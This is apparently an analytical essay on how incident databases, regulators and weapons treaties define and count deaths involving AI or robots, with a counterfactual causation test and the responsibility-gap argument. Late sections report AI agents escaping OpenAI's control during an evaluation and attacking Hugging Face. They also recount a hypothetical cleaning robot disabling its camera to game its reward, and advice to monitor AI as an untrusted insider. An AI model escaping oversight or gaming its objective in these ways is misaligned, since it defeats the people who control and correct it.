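They describe AI as machine abilities that people commonly associate with human intelligence, such as prediction, classification, perception and pattern recognition. An AI system can also include sensors, written rules, mechanical parts and human operators, so a whole car can count as an AI system even though some of its parts, such as the brakes, are not intelligent.

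Editors decide whether AI was implicated by asking whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. AI need not be the only or main cause, and a failure to detect something is enough. By this test, AI was implicated in Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe, because Uber's software misread what its sensors had detected, but not in the 2025 crash in San Francisco, because the Waymo was standing at a red light.

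The database also covers near misses. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as near harm, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually doesn't, because a built-in safeguard worked.

The database's editors record what public sources allege and word it cautiously. They do not investigate whether each allegation is true, so an entry is not a finding that AI killed someone.

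Some older entries do not fit the current rule well. The database lists the 2015 death at Volkswagen's Baunatal factory, although its own classifiers noted that no AI was connected with the robot. It also lists the 737 MAX crashes, in which MCAS compared a single reading with a threshold. Atherton and McGregor do not require editors revising older entries to research the systems involved, which may be one reason such cases remain.

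Some entries also carry labels from a taxonomy by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET distinguishes systems that act with nobody supervising (human out of the loop), systems that act while a person watches and can override them (human on the loop), and systems that make suggestions to a person who decides (human in the loop).

The levels measure supervision and are a poor guide to how much a machine can choose. Nobody was watching the die-casting robot in 1984, so it ranks as high on this scale as the drone in Zaporizhzhia, even though it could only carry out the next step of its program. Uber's car had a supervisor, so it would rank as less autonomous than either.

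### The OECD's monitor

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions.

"Infers" is the important word. A neural network clearly infers when it labels a shape as a bicycle, unlike a stamping machine that runs on a timer. It is harder to say whether MCAS infers, because Boeing's engineers decided in advance which sensor readings should make it move the tail.

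The OECD also runs a monitor that searches the news for AI incidents. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor retrieves events tagged with concepts such as artificial intelligence, self-driving cars and facial recognition, and language models then classify them. This search is likely to miss a factory death if reporters wrote only that a machine had crushed someone, regardless of the machine's software.

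The monitor does list Ukraine's reported drone test near Bakhmut. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* says the test qualifies because the use of an autonomous AI system directly led to injury or harm to people. That applies the definition correctly if the story is true. But the entry also calls the test the first "confirmed" case of AI causing deaths in combat, though the only source was the head of a company that makes the drones.

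AI generated both the summary and the reason, and they come with a notice not to treat them as the OECD's official views. The entry lists the affected group as "workers", although they were Russian soldiers.

### The EU's reporting duty

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD, but its preamble says the definition should not cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. That exclusion leaves out the 1984 robot and probably MCAS. It may also leave out Patriot, since people wrote the criteria its computer used to classify an aircraft as a missile.

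The Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, or certain other kinds of serious damage. Companies that provide high-risk AI systems must report such incidents to the authorities, within ten days at most if someone has died. This duty was originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, in some cases until August 2028.

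The reporting duty has large gaps. The Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it covers no weapons. As adopted in 2024, it also leaves the safety systems of cars and aircraft almost entirely to separate laws on those vehicles. If Herzberg had died in Munich with the Act in force, it would not have required Uber to report her death, although other laws would have applied.

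Even a rule that covers the right machines can miss the events it was written for. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew up eight criteria for when to escalate an AI incident and tried them on ten real and constructed incidents. They identified design patterns that cause incidents to be systematically missed, and found that such criteria depend on groundwork such as definitions. A company that does not think its machine contains AI, for example, won't ask whether an accident was serious.

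### American crash and injury records

A 2021 order from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, covers crashes in which an automated driving system, or a driver assistance system that both steers and controls speed, was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. Companies must report these crashes if they have certain outcomes, such as a death or a trip to hospital. They do not have to decide whether the system counts as AI or establish that the software was at fault.

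Waymo reported two crashes from July 2026 in which another car hit a cyclist or pedestrian. In Miami Beach, a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist, and the bicycle slid into a Waymo that had already stopped. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* quotes the company as saying it reported the crash because someone had gone to hospital. In Los Angeles, a car struck a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and then hit a Waymo. According to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*, Waymo's report to the regulator includes the pedestrian's serious injury, which happened before the car hit the Waymo.

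It makes sense to collect such cases because companies that had to report only the crashes their cars had caused would be judging their own fault before the regulator had seen any evidence. But readers can easily mistake a total from these reports for a count of people hurt by robotaxis.

The order also does not require companies to report a crash in a car that has automatic emergency braking but no driving automation, even if the braking software failed to recognise a pedestrian. The industry's standard does not classify automatic emergency braking as driving automation.

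The American census of fatal work injuries included the robot deaths that Layne counted, but it had no code to identify them as robot deaths. The census would not include Herzberg, because she was not at work when she died.

### A register of robots

The Machine Record describes itself as a public register of incidents involving commercial physical robots. The robots need not use AI, and they range from Waymo's cars to machines that resemble the Unimate of 1984.

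The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Crushed By Palletizer Machine* describes the death of a machine operator at a cheese manufacturer in February 2024. The operator was running a palletizer, a machine that stacks boxes on pallets, and may have gone inside to straighten a crooked box. A sweeper arm pinned the operator against a column.

The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* concerns a 63-year-old who had adjusted a sensor in a robotic cell in March 2018. The worker asked for a restart to check the fix, watched three robots complete two cycles, and stepped towards one of them during the third. The robot came down on the worker's head. Neither account suggests that the robot had more than one action available.

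The register has stricter evidence requirements than the OECD's monitor. Each case needs either a document from a regulator or court, or news reports from two independent websites. The only source for the palletizer case is a record from the workplace safety regulator. That record makes it more likely that the accident happened as described, but it has no bearing on whether a palletizer belongs on the same list as a robotaxi.

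Lawmakers also struggle to define robots. In *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is*, Alden and Michael (2026) warn that a law aimed at warehouse robots can accidentally cover robot vacuum cleaners, while a law aimed at humanoids can miss an equally vulnerable machine that has wheels instead of legs. They recommend basing regulation on a machine's autonomy rather than its physical form.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has proposed grading robots' control systems by autonomy. Its paper *The two axes of robot classification* defines a system as non-autonomous if people determine all its movements, either by programming them beforehand or by remote control. A low-autonomy system uses its sensors to adapt its movements and chooses among sequences that people have specified. High autonomy is the level above that.

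The 1984 robot would be graded non-autonomous, and the forklift that killed a man in Washington State would be graded low autonomy, since it could steer itself around a warehouse and wait or go on its own. If The Machine Record graded each case this way, readers could separate the palletizer from the Waymo without removing either.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". Engaging a target means attacking it. The directive classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected. UN guidance quoted by Jurist, a legal news site, describes autonomous weapons as those that "identify, select and engage targets" without human intervention. The UN expert group that has been discussing these weapons uses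 a similar test in its draft text.

None of these definitions requires AI. The Israeli Harpy meets them by following a simple written rule, which is to dive on any air-defence radar it detects. A drone that uses a neural network to lock onto and follow a vehicle does not meet them if a pilot marked the vehicle first.

The definitions also depend on what a weapon can do, regardless of what it did in a particular attack. If investigators are right about the code on the Zaporizhzhia drone, it was an autonomous weapon even if it hit the wall before selecting a target. A list of people killed by autonomous weapons could therefore include deaths in which autonomy made no difference.

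The word "select" is the hardest to apply. In automatic mode, Patriot is autonomous under the directive even when a crew is watching. In semi-automatic mode, the operator who approves a launch formally selects the target, but may only be confirming the computer's choice.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. In 2023 they asked the treaty's expert group to draw up elements of an agreement, but left open whether it would be binding. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, prepared a draft. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 42 countries said in September 2025 that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 countries had said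 so.

The member states met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do next. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and that a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort.

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, a weaker commitment, so the total number of supporters is a little uncertain.

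The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal that every other state supports. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law governs autonomous weapons and raised procedural objections.

By Løvold's account, supporters of a treaty gave up most of their text on the last night. At around 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

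The conference gave the expert group a mandate to develop an instrument by consensus during 2027 and 2028. States will decide only afterwards whether the instrument should be binding.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had presided, called the mandate "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). But the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold concluded that governments serious about such rules would have to pursue them elsewhere.

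The Swiss have a point, since the experts' task in 2023 was to formulate elements of an instrument and they now have to write the instrument. But Russia and the United States can each block the result, or any attempt to make it binding. An agreed legal definition of an autonomous weapon is therefore unlikely under this convention before the end of 2028. Even if one is agreed, it would be meant to settle which weapons armies may use, and would not necessarily require anyone to count the people those weapons kill.

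### Six cases under the same rules

The table applies each rule's wording to six cases, as though all the rules had been in force when and where each death happened. The numbers in brackets are deaths.

| Case | AI Incident Database | OECD definition | EU reporting duty | US crash order | The Machine Record | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die-casting robot, 1984 (1) | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
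| South Korean robot, 2023 (1) | Depends on the sensor | Depends on the sensor | Doubtful | No | Yes | No |
| MCAS, 2018 and 2019 (346) | Unclear, but listed | Probably not | No | No | No | No |
| Uber car in Tempe, 2018 (1) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Patriot, 2003 (3) | Yes | Unclear | No | No | No | In automatic mode |
| Zaporizhzhia drone, 2026 (3) | Probably | Probably | No | No | No | Yes, if investigators are right |

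No case satisfies every rule. Tempe comes closest, but the EU's duty would not apply to it. The MCAS crashes killed far more people than the other five cases combined, but no rule in the table clearly covers them.

If the South Korean robot recognised boxes with a camera and software, it had perception in Atherton and McGregor's sense, and its mistake implicates AI in the man's death. If it had only a simple detector, no AI was involved. It is doubtful that the EU's duty would apply in either case, because the robot would also have to qualify as a high-risk system.

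Whether Patriot counts as AI can depend on which of two similar-seeming definitions one uses. Atherton and McGregor's list of abilities includes classification, and Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as a missile. Under the OECD's wording, someone could argue that the computer inferred nothing and only matched the track against criteria that people had written.

Both the AI databases and the weapons definitions would include the Zaporizhzhia deaths, but for different reasons. The deaths would fit the weapons definitions only because the drone had software that could select a propane tank as a target. The databases could include them even without that software, because the drone also navigated by comparing camera images with stored pictures, which is a form of perception. A sceptical editor might still object that a simpler drone on a set course could have hit the same wall.

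### How the rule changes the count

The six cases account for 355 deaths. If the rule requires inference and applying written criteria does not qualify, only the four deaths in Tempe and Zaporizhzhia count, or five if the South Korean robot had software that recognised objects. If applying written criteria does qualify, the three Patriot deaths and 346 MCAS deaths also count, for a total of 353 or 354. Including every programmable machine brings the total to 355, because it adds the operator who died in 1984 and includes the South Korean worker regardless of the robot's software.

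Almost all the difference comes from MCAS, which accounts for 97 per cent of the total. People can use the same six cases to argue, without getting a fact wrong, that AI has killed hundreds of people or very few, depending on whether they include MCAS.

Counts of factory robot deaths shrink when they include only machines that use AI. Layne's 41 deaths all count as robot deaths, but probably very few would count as AI deaths, although the short official accounts may not describe the machines well enough to be sure. For robotaxis, counting every death in which the vehicle was involved includes all three fatal Waymo crashes, but requiring proof that the vehicle caused the death excludes all of them so far.

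Counting incidents instead of deaths can obscure how many people died. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, a separate event with the same system, a similar cause and similar harm is a "variant" of an earlier incident. The Ethiopian crash would be a variant of the Lion Air crash, so the 346 deaths could appear as one incident with one variant. One set of labels in the AI Incident Database records loss of life as yes or no, so Herzberg's death gets the same value as the loss of an airliner.

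A precise definition also can't make up for missing cases. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of how companies and others respond to AI harms, sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics. A robotaxi crash in San Francisco makes the news within hours, but the reported drone killings near Bakhmut stayed out of it for about two years.

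## Range of motion, autonomy or learning: which one separates the cases

A criterion for AI-safety cases is useful if it separates deaths that had different causes and needed different remedies. For example, the operator killed by a die-casting robot in 1984 and Elaine Herzberg, killed by an Uber car in Tempe, could both be counted as deaths caused by robots. A better fence would probably have saved the operator, while Herzberg needed a car that could predict where she was walking. The main candidates for the criterion are the machine's range of motion, the absence of a human operator, choice based on sensing, and learned behaviour.

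### Three meanings of an AI-safety case

Calling a death an AI-safety case can mean any of three things:

- An AI component played some part in the events.
- The death resulted from how the machine chose its action.
- The machine pursued something that its makers did not intend.

A machine's involvement in a death is little evidence that it caused the death, as the 2025 San Francisco crash involving a stationary Waymo showed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) define AI safety as research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. The definition they defend is one of the widest in the field and covers everything from biased software to global catastrophes, but it still requires the system to cause some of the harm.

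They object to a much narrower use of "AI safety", which restricts the field to catastrophic risks from future systems. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), for example, describes AI safety as focusing on the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. That definition would exclude all the deaths in factories and on roads.

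*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an accident as a situation in which a designer had some task in mind, but the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". The paper adds that this happens in almost any kind of engineering. Its description fits a boiler explosion as well as it fits MCAS, but it does not fit a weapon that kills the people it was meant to kill. If the ten drones near Bakhmut worked as their maker says, the soldiers' deaths were not accidents in this sense, even though the soldiers died because the drones chose them as targets. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) has the same limit, since it defines AI safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes.

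Amodei and colleagues sorted machine-learning accidents by what had gone wrong. Designers may give a system the wrong goal, be unable to check its behaviour often enough, or give it the right goal but poor training data. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for an office free of messes has the wrong goal, because it might disable its own camera so that it cannot find any. A robot with the right goal might still be dangerous on a factory floor if it had learned to clean only in offices.

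*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, makes a similar distinction. It defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. In a mistake, the system doesn't know that harm will follow. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. The paper uses "know" very broadly. A system counts as knowing if its harmful output stems from the system or its training, rather than from surroundings it had no information about. The Tempe crash might count as misalignment by this standard, since the car detected Herzberg but misinterpreted the data. But nothing suggests that the car was pursuing any goal except its route.

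No documented death clearly involves a machine that pursued an unintended goal. The best recent example of this behavior caused no deaths. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part over six days, according to *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files while trying to find a way past a hacking evaluation.

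The fatal cases can therefore only test the idea of a death that resulted from how a machine chose. Such a death requires a choice by definition, so the presence of choice proves nothing by itself. The important questions are whether deaths involving choice also differ in cause and remedy, and whether another criterion would separate the cases better.

### Joints, reach and the missing operator

Range of motion is the easiest criterion to rule out, because many joints don't show that a machine's choice caused harm, and a machine's choice can cause harm without them. An arm with six joints can crush a mechanic while running a fixed program. The Therac-25 killed patients without striking them, MCAS moved only one hinged surface, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no body.

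The absence of an operator doesn't separate the cases either. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel in Tempe, and two pilots were fighting MCAS over the Java Sea, so a machine's choice can contribute to a death with an operator present. A landmine can also kill without an operator, though it hardly makes a decision. Human Rights Watch (2018) points out that when the victim sets off a mine, no human operator controls when it explodes or whom it kills.

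### The landmine objection

Landmines also cast doubt on choice as a criterion. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon as one that applies force in response to what its sensors measure, using a general profile of its target. The definition does not require AI, and the paper lists weight among the signals and calls mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. If a mine selects its victims, machines were doing so long before computers existed, and choice does not separate the new deaths from the old.

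Sari (2026) replies in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that to select something is to prefer it to alternatives according to some criteria. A mine reacts to whoever disturbs it, without comparing targets. The Harpy searches an area, compares the radar signals it detects with a library of hostile ones, and may have to choose which of several matches to attack first. Sari would therefore call the Harpy's behaviour selection, even though its rule is simple.

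This reply works well for a tripwire but is weaker for an anti-tank mine that explodes only under something much heavier than a person, because a weight threshold is a criterion, much like the angle of attack at which MCAS activated.

The cases are better distinguished by what the machine can get wrong. A tractor that sets off an anti-tank mine is heavy enough to trigger it. The mistake was made by the people who laid the mine and assumed that only tanks would pass. MCAS, however, acted as though the nose was too high when it wasn't, and Patriot's computer classified a Tornado as a missile. The difference is one of degree, since people also set the thresholds behind Patriot's label. But Patriot could assign any of several labels and revise them as the aircraft's path changed, while a mine has only one, irreversible response.

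The ICRC also objects to saying that such weapons make a "decision", because a person always decides to launch the attack. This argument is about who must obey the law, and it is compatible with the narrower point that nobody chose the particular person or vehicle the weapon hit.

### Written rules and learned behaviour

If the criterion is whether a machine chooses its actions based on what it senses, it includes machines with very simple rules, such as MCAS and the thermostat. A critic could fairly object that it covers almost anything with a sensor and a switch.

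Requiring that a machine learn would exclude simple machines such as MCAS and the thermostat and keep the Uber car and the Zaporizhzhia drone, but it would also exclude Patriot, whose misclassification of the Tornado closely resembled Uber's failure. Writers on AI accidents also use examples involving software that programmers wrote by hand. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) illustrates such accidents with the loss of the Mariner 1 spacecraft, which it attributes to a single missing hyphen in the software.

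A machine may also have learned behaviour that did not cause the death. The Insider reports that the Zaporizhzhia drone was trained to recognise propane tanks, but it crashed before reaching one, so this training may have had no effect on who died.

Learning matters more after an accident, because a fault in a trained network is harder to find and correct, whether or not the machine's choice killed anyone. Investigators could recommend narrower criteria for Patriot. If a trained network makes the same kind of error, engineers have to change the training examples, retrain the network and test the result.

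The table gives a counterexample to each criterion in both directions, where there is one.

| Criterion | Meets it, but the machine's choice was not the cause | Lacks it, but the machine's choice contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Many joints or a long reach | Die-casting robot, 1984 | MCAS |
| No human operator | Waymo in San Francisco, 2025 | Uber car in Tempe |
| Able to choose from what it senses | Waymo in San Francisco, 2025 | None, by definition |
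| Learned behaviour | Waymo in San Francisco, 2025 | Patriot, 2003 |

The Waymo could choose its actions, had learned from data and had no driver, but it was standing still when a speeding Tesla caused the crash. The ability to choose is therefore not enough to separate the cases, because the machine's choice must also be connected to the death.

### A counterfactual test

One way to establish the connection is to ask whether the machine, with the same sensors and moving parts, would have prevented the death by selecting a different action already available to it.

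The die-casting robot fails this test. The operator would have lived if the robot had stopped before reaching him, but it could only carry out the next step of its program.

MCAS passes this test with a reservation. It could have left the stabiliser alone, and the Lion Air crew would then have had some false alarms and an aircraft they could fly. But its rule always lowered the nose on a reading like the one it received, and it didn't have the information it needed to act correctly. That information was available from the aircraft's second angle-of-attack vane, so the answer depends partly on whether "the machine" means the software or the whole aircraft.

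The Uber car passes more clearly. Suppose that its software had correctly predicted Herzberg's path three seconds before the impact, when the car was about 57 metres away and travelling at about 20 metres per second. Uber's programmed delay of one second would have used up 20 metres, leaving 37. Braking at Uber's own limit of 0.71 g, the car needed

20² ÷ (2 × 0.71 × 9.81) ≈ 29 metres

to stop. This ignores the moment that brakes take to reach full force, but the margin is about eight metres. The car could have stopped under the very rules that made it slow to react. Only its interpretation of the scene had to change, and its radar had first detected her more than two seconds before that point.

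In Zaporizhzhia, the result is unknown, because the published evidence does not show whether the drone could detect the building and steer around it.

Investigators can sometimes check such claims directly. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) explains that an analyst with access to an artificial agent and its environment can reset an episode, change one thing and watch what the agent does. Without that access, the analyst has to infer the answer from similar agents, if any exist.

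Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a much more demanding test, meant to identify agents rather than causes of death. For them, an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. They imagine a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It ends up on the side it chose 75 per cent of the time and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 per cent. By going right, the mouse gets the cheese with probability

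0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 for going left. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left instead.

A thermostat would not adapt like this. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. MCAS would also have kept sending the same commands if a mechanic had reversed the tail motor. Kenton and colleagues would not generally count a trained system as an agent once training has stopped, although they would count the training process, which adapts. By this standard, the machines in the fatal cases probably weren't agents, even where their choices killed people.

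### The objection from a cleverer controller

One objection to the counterfactual test is that it could make every accident an AI-safety case, since a controller with enough sensors and good enough software could have prevented almost any of these deaths. Sanderson and colleagues noted that software could have reversed the 1984 robot when it met an obstruction. A camera in a Victorian mill could in principle have detected a man caught in a strap and disengaged the shaft.

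This objection mostly fails because the comparison is between machines as built, and a mill with a camera and a clutch is a different machine. The people who built or owned the mill chose to leave them out, just as they might have left out a fence. AI might prevent many industrial deaths, and that could matter a great deal, but leaving out a safeguard is still their decision and not the machine's, however sophisticated the safeguard would have been.

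The answer is less clear for software that companies keep updating. Uber estimated that its revised program would have recognised Herzberg in time, but that program was not in the car, so the estimate can't show that the original machine had a better choice. The calculation above can, because it leaves Uber's braking rules unchanged, although it assumes a correct prediction that the original software might never have made for someone crossing away from a crosswalk. The test is more useful if it treats an interpretation as open to a machine when its sensors supplied the evidence and its software could represent the right answer. Uber's software had a class for pedestrians and could predict a path across the car's lane. A stricter reader could say that the car as built was bound to get her path wrong, but on that reading no machine with fixed software ever had an alternative, and the test would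 exclude them all.

Better control also has physical limits. No command could have held the Lohatla gun in position through a broken connection. Amodei and colleagues note that stopping isn't always safe, because a robot carrying a heavy box may do harm if it suddenly stops. Once the arm had pinned the die-casting operator against the pole, a stop command would not have freed him.

### The case for continuity

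In *Robots Are Already Killing People*, Schneier and Ottenheimer (2023) argue that AI-related robot deaths are "no different from the robot accidents of the past". They compare AI with steam boilers, which companies once described as too complex for hurried safety rules. An explosion at the Grover Shoe Factory in 1905 led to regulation, and the dangers became understandable once the American Society of Mechanical Engineers demanded risk analysis and openness. Schneier and Ottenheimer see the same pattern in aviation, where early deaths forced the government to regulate and investigators now examine every airline crash.

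Schneier and Ottenheimer's history of regulation is more persuasive than their account of the robots. They quote the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy's claim that the robot that killed Kenji Urada determined "the most efficient way to eliminate the threat". Nothing in the accounts of his death suggests that the robot could recognise a threat, let alone compare ways of removing it. Describing an old factory arm this way makes it seem much like a Tesla on Autopilot. They also worry that robots are moving from killing people by accident to "deciding" to kill them, which would distinguish these robots from earlier machines.

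Charles Perrow's theory of accidents supports the case for continuity better. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written partly in response to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, Perrow argued that catastrophic failures are bound to happen in some hazardous systems. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) summarises the two conditions: the parts interact in complex ways, so people cannot foresee every combination of faults, and they are tightly coupled, so one fault quickly leads to another. The Tornado shootdown fits well because it involved several faults in the aircraft and the battery, none likely to kill anyone on its own, and the crew had about a minute to make sense of them.

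Perrow's theory does not cover the mill shafts, because an unfenced shaft is a simple and obvious danger. It also does not cover every complicated disaster. Perrow concluded that the Bhopal chemical leak, the Challenger explosion and Chernobyl involved serious failures of management and were not inevitable results of the technology. Much the same is true of the 737 MAX crashes, since Boeing could have required MCAS to compare both vanes, and of the Tempe death, since Uber had removed the second operator from its cars. The theory shows that a machine can fail in unexpected ways without being intelligent, but it does not explain most of these deaths.

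Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, developed a broader approach that treats safety as a problem of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) says this approach closely ties safety to avoiding loss of control over the whole system. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies the approach to advanced AI, defines a controller as anything that makes decisions and issues commands to keep a process within limits. It can be a person, a team, a computer program or an AI agent. A command is unsafe if it leads to a hazard in a particular situation. The operator in Tyler who told the Therac-25 to proceed gave an unsafe command, and so did MCAS when it lowered the nose. Engineers can analyse both with the same method, even if every component worked as specified.

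Seen this way, autonomy moves some commands from people to software without creating a new kind of accident. In Tempe the software did not brake in time, Vasquez did not take over, and her supervisors rarely reviewed the video. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, stress these human failures and argue that Uber and Tesla were in effect testing unfinished products on public roads, where one should expect failures, and that the lack of adequate safeguards mattered more than the particular error. The NTSB gave Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed the company's failings among the contributing factors, so Raji and Dobbe go too far in writing that it declared Uber's safety culture the official cause. Still, the wider pattern they describe is real, and it also occurred in Victorian factories.

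Organisations therefore failed in very similar ways in the earlier and later cases. Owners and companies knew of a danger, or should have, and relied on people to avoid it. The immediate cause can still differ. In 1984 poor safeguards allowed a machine's fixed movement to reach a man, and in 2018 they allowed a machine's wrong prediction to go uncorrected.

### Machines that must work among people

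The cases differ more clearly in their remedies. Fences, interlocks and lockout protect people without anyone having to predict what the machine will do. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies Leveson's ideas to AI, describes redesign that eliminates a hazard as the gold standard for safety. Where people have no reason to be near a machine, separating them from it comes close to eliminating the hazard.

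According to the ICRC, armies may also use barriers to keep civilians away from autonomous weapons, many of which are fixed in place.

People cannot be kept apart from a machine whose job is to move among them. Ordinary cars already posed this problem, but their drivers watch for pedestrians. When a car drives itself without an attentive supervisor, no person is watching for pedestrians and no barrier protects them. This combination did not exist in the mills, and it makes decision-making autonomy matter for preventing deaths as well as for classifying them.

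The new remedies are still recognisably engineering. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary practices such as testing to substantially reduce AI mistakes. They also suggest making systems more capable, keeping them out of extremely high-stakes situations, checking the safety of their actions, and deploying them in stages. A robotaxi company that begins on a few mapped streets with a supervisor on board is following part of this advice. Leveson's methods may also help, although *Unsafe at any AUC* lists whether they are useful for AI systems as an open question.

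The lack of time to intervene is also not entirely new. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI agents act autonomously, which makes it harder for people to step in before a failure causes harm. But the Therac-25 had a human operator at the keyboard, and its first burst was over in less than a second.

A machine that can get around its own safeguards would be a bigger change. A press's guard and a robot's power cutoff work because the machine does nothing to defeat them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face hacked their way out of OpenAI's control. For misaligned systems, Shah and colleagues recommend treating the AI as an untrusted insider, with monitoring and limited access, in case training has failed to give it the right goals. Better fences, sensors, rules, training or supervision could have prevented the deaths since 1979 without safeguards of this kind.

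### Why reach and force still matter

Range of motion helps determine whom a machine can reach, but not why it moved. If an arm can extend equally far in every direction, doubling its reach from two metres to four multiplies the volume it can sweep by eight, from about 34 to 268 cubic metres. The longer arm is no more autonomous, but it can reach a mechanic standing in more places.

A machine's speed and mass affect how badly it injures people. The energy of a moving object increases with the square of its speed. In three of Volvo's 20 simulations of the Tempe crash, the car still hit Herzberg, but at less than 10 mph instead of 39, and so with less than a fifteenth of the energy. She might have survived a collision at that speed.

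Some machines do great damage without moving far, because of what they control. Amodei and colleagues illustrate this in discussing "empowerment", a measure of how precisely an agent can influence its surroundings. If each action reliably has a different result, empowerment in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. An arm that can move to any of 64 positions has six bits of empowerment. A button that can cut off electricity to a million homes gives an agent only one bit, because the agent can only press it or leave it alone. MCAS was closer to the button, because it had few options but they controlled the tail of an airliner.

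Dietterich (2018) argues in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that more powerful technology magnifies design errors and human failures. He writes that an angry man with only his fists cannot hurt very many people. Similarly, limiting a machine's speed, force and reach reduces the harm from a wrong classification, a broken part or a colleague who presses the start button too soon. Japan's first robot safety rules took account of this by exempting machines with very weak motors.

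## Who is responsible when a machine's choice kills

After a death, people want to know who should pay compensation, who deserves blame and whether anyone committed a crime. Some philosophers argue that when a machine's choice caused the death, it may be unfair to blame anyone. They call this a responsibility gap. Victims' families may still get compensation, because some laws require companies to pay even if nobody was at fault.

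### The argument for a gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts with how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. A manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who follows it takes responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, a man who burns down his house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is to blame.

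A machine that learns as it works does not fit this scheme, because nobody can fully describe its behaviour in advance. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns that galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a child. Neither the manufacturer nor the parents instructed it to gallop. Machines that learn by trial and error also cannot avoid making some mistakes.

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) makes a similar argument about weapons. He imagines a pilotless aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow asks who should stand trial for this war crime. The programmers may have warned buyers that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, and it may since have learned things they could not predict. The commander sent it into battle, but his orders did not determine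 what it did there. Nobody could really punish the aircraft unless it could suffer.

Combined, their argument is:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a death only if they had enough control over its cause, which includes being able to foresee what might happen.
2. Some machines act in ways that their makers and users can neither foresee nor control, because the machines learn as they work or choose their own targets.
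3. When such an action kills, it is therefore unfair to hold the makers or users responsible.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
5. For some deaths, therefore, there is nobody whom it is fair to hold responsible.

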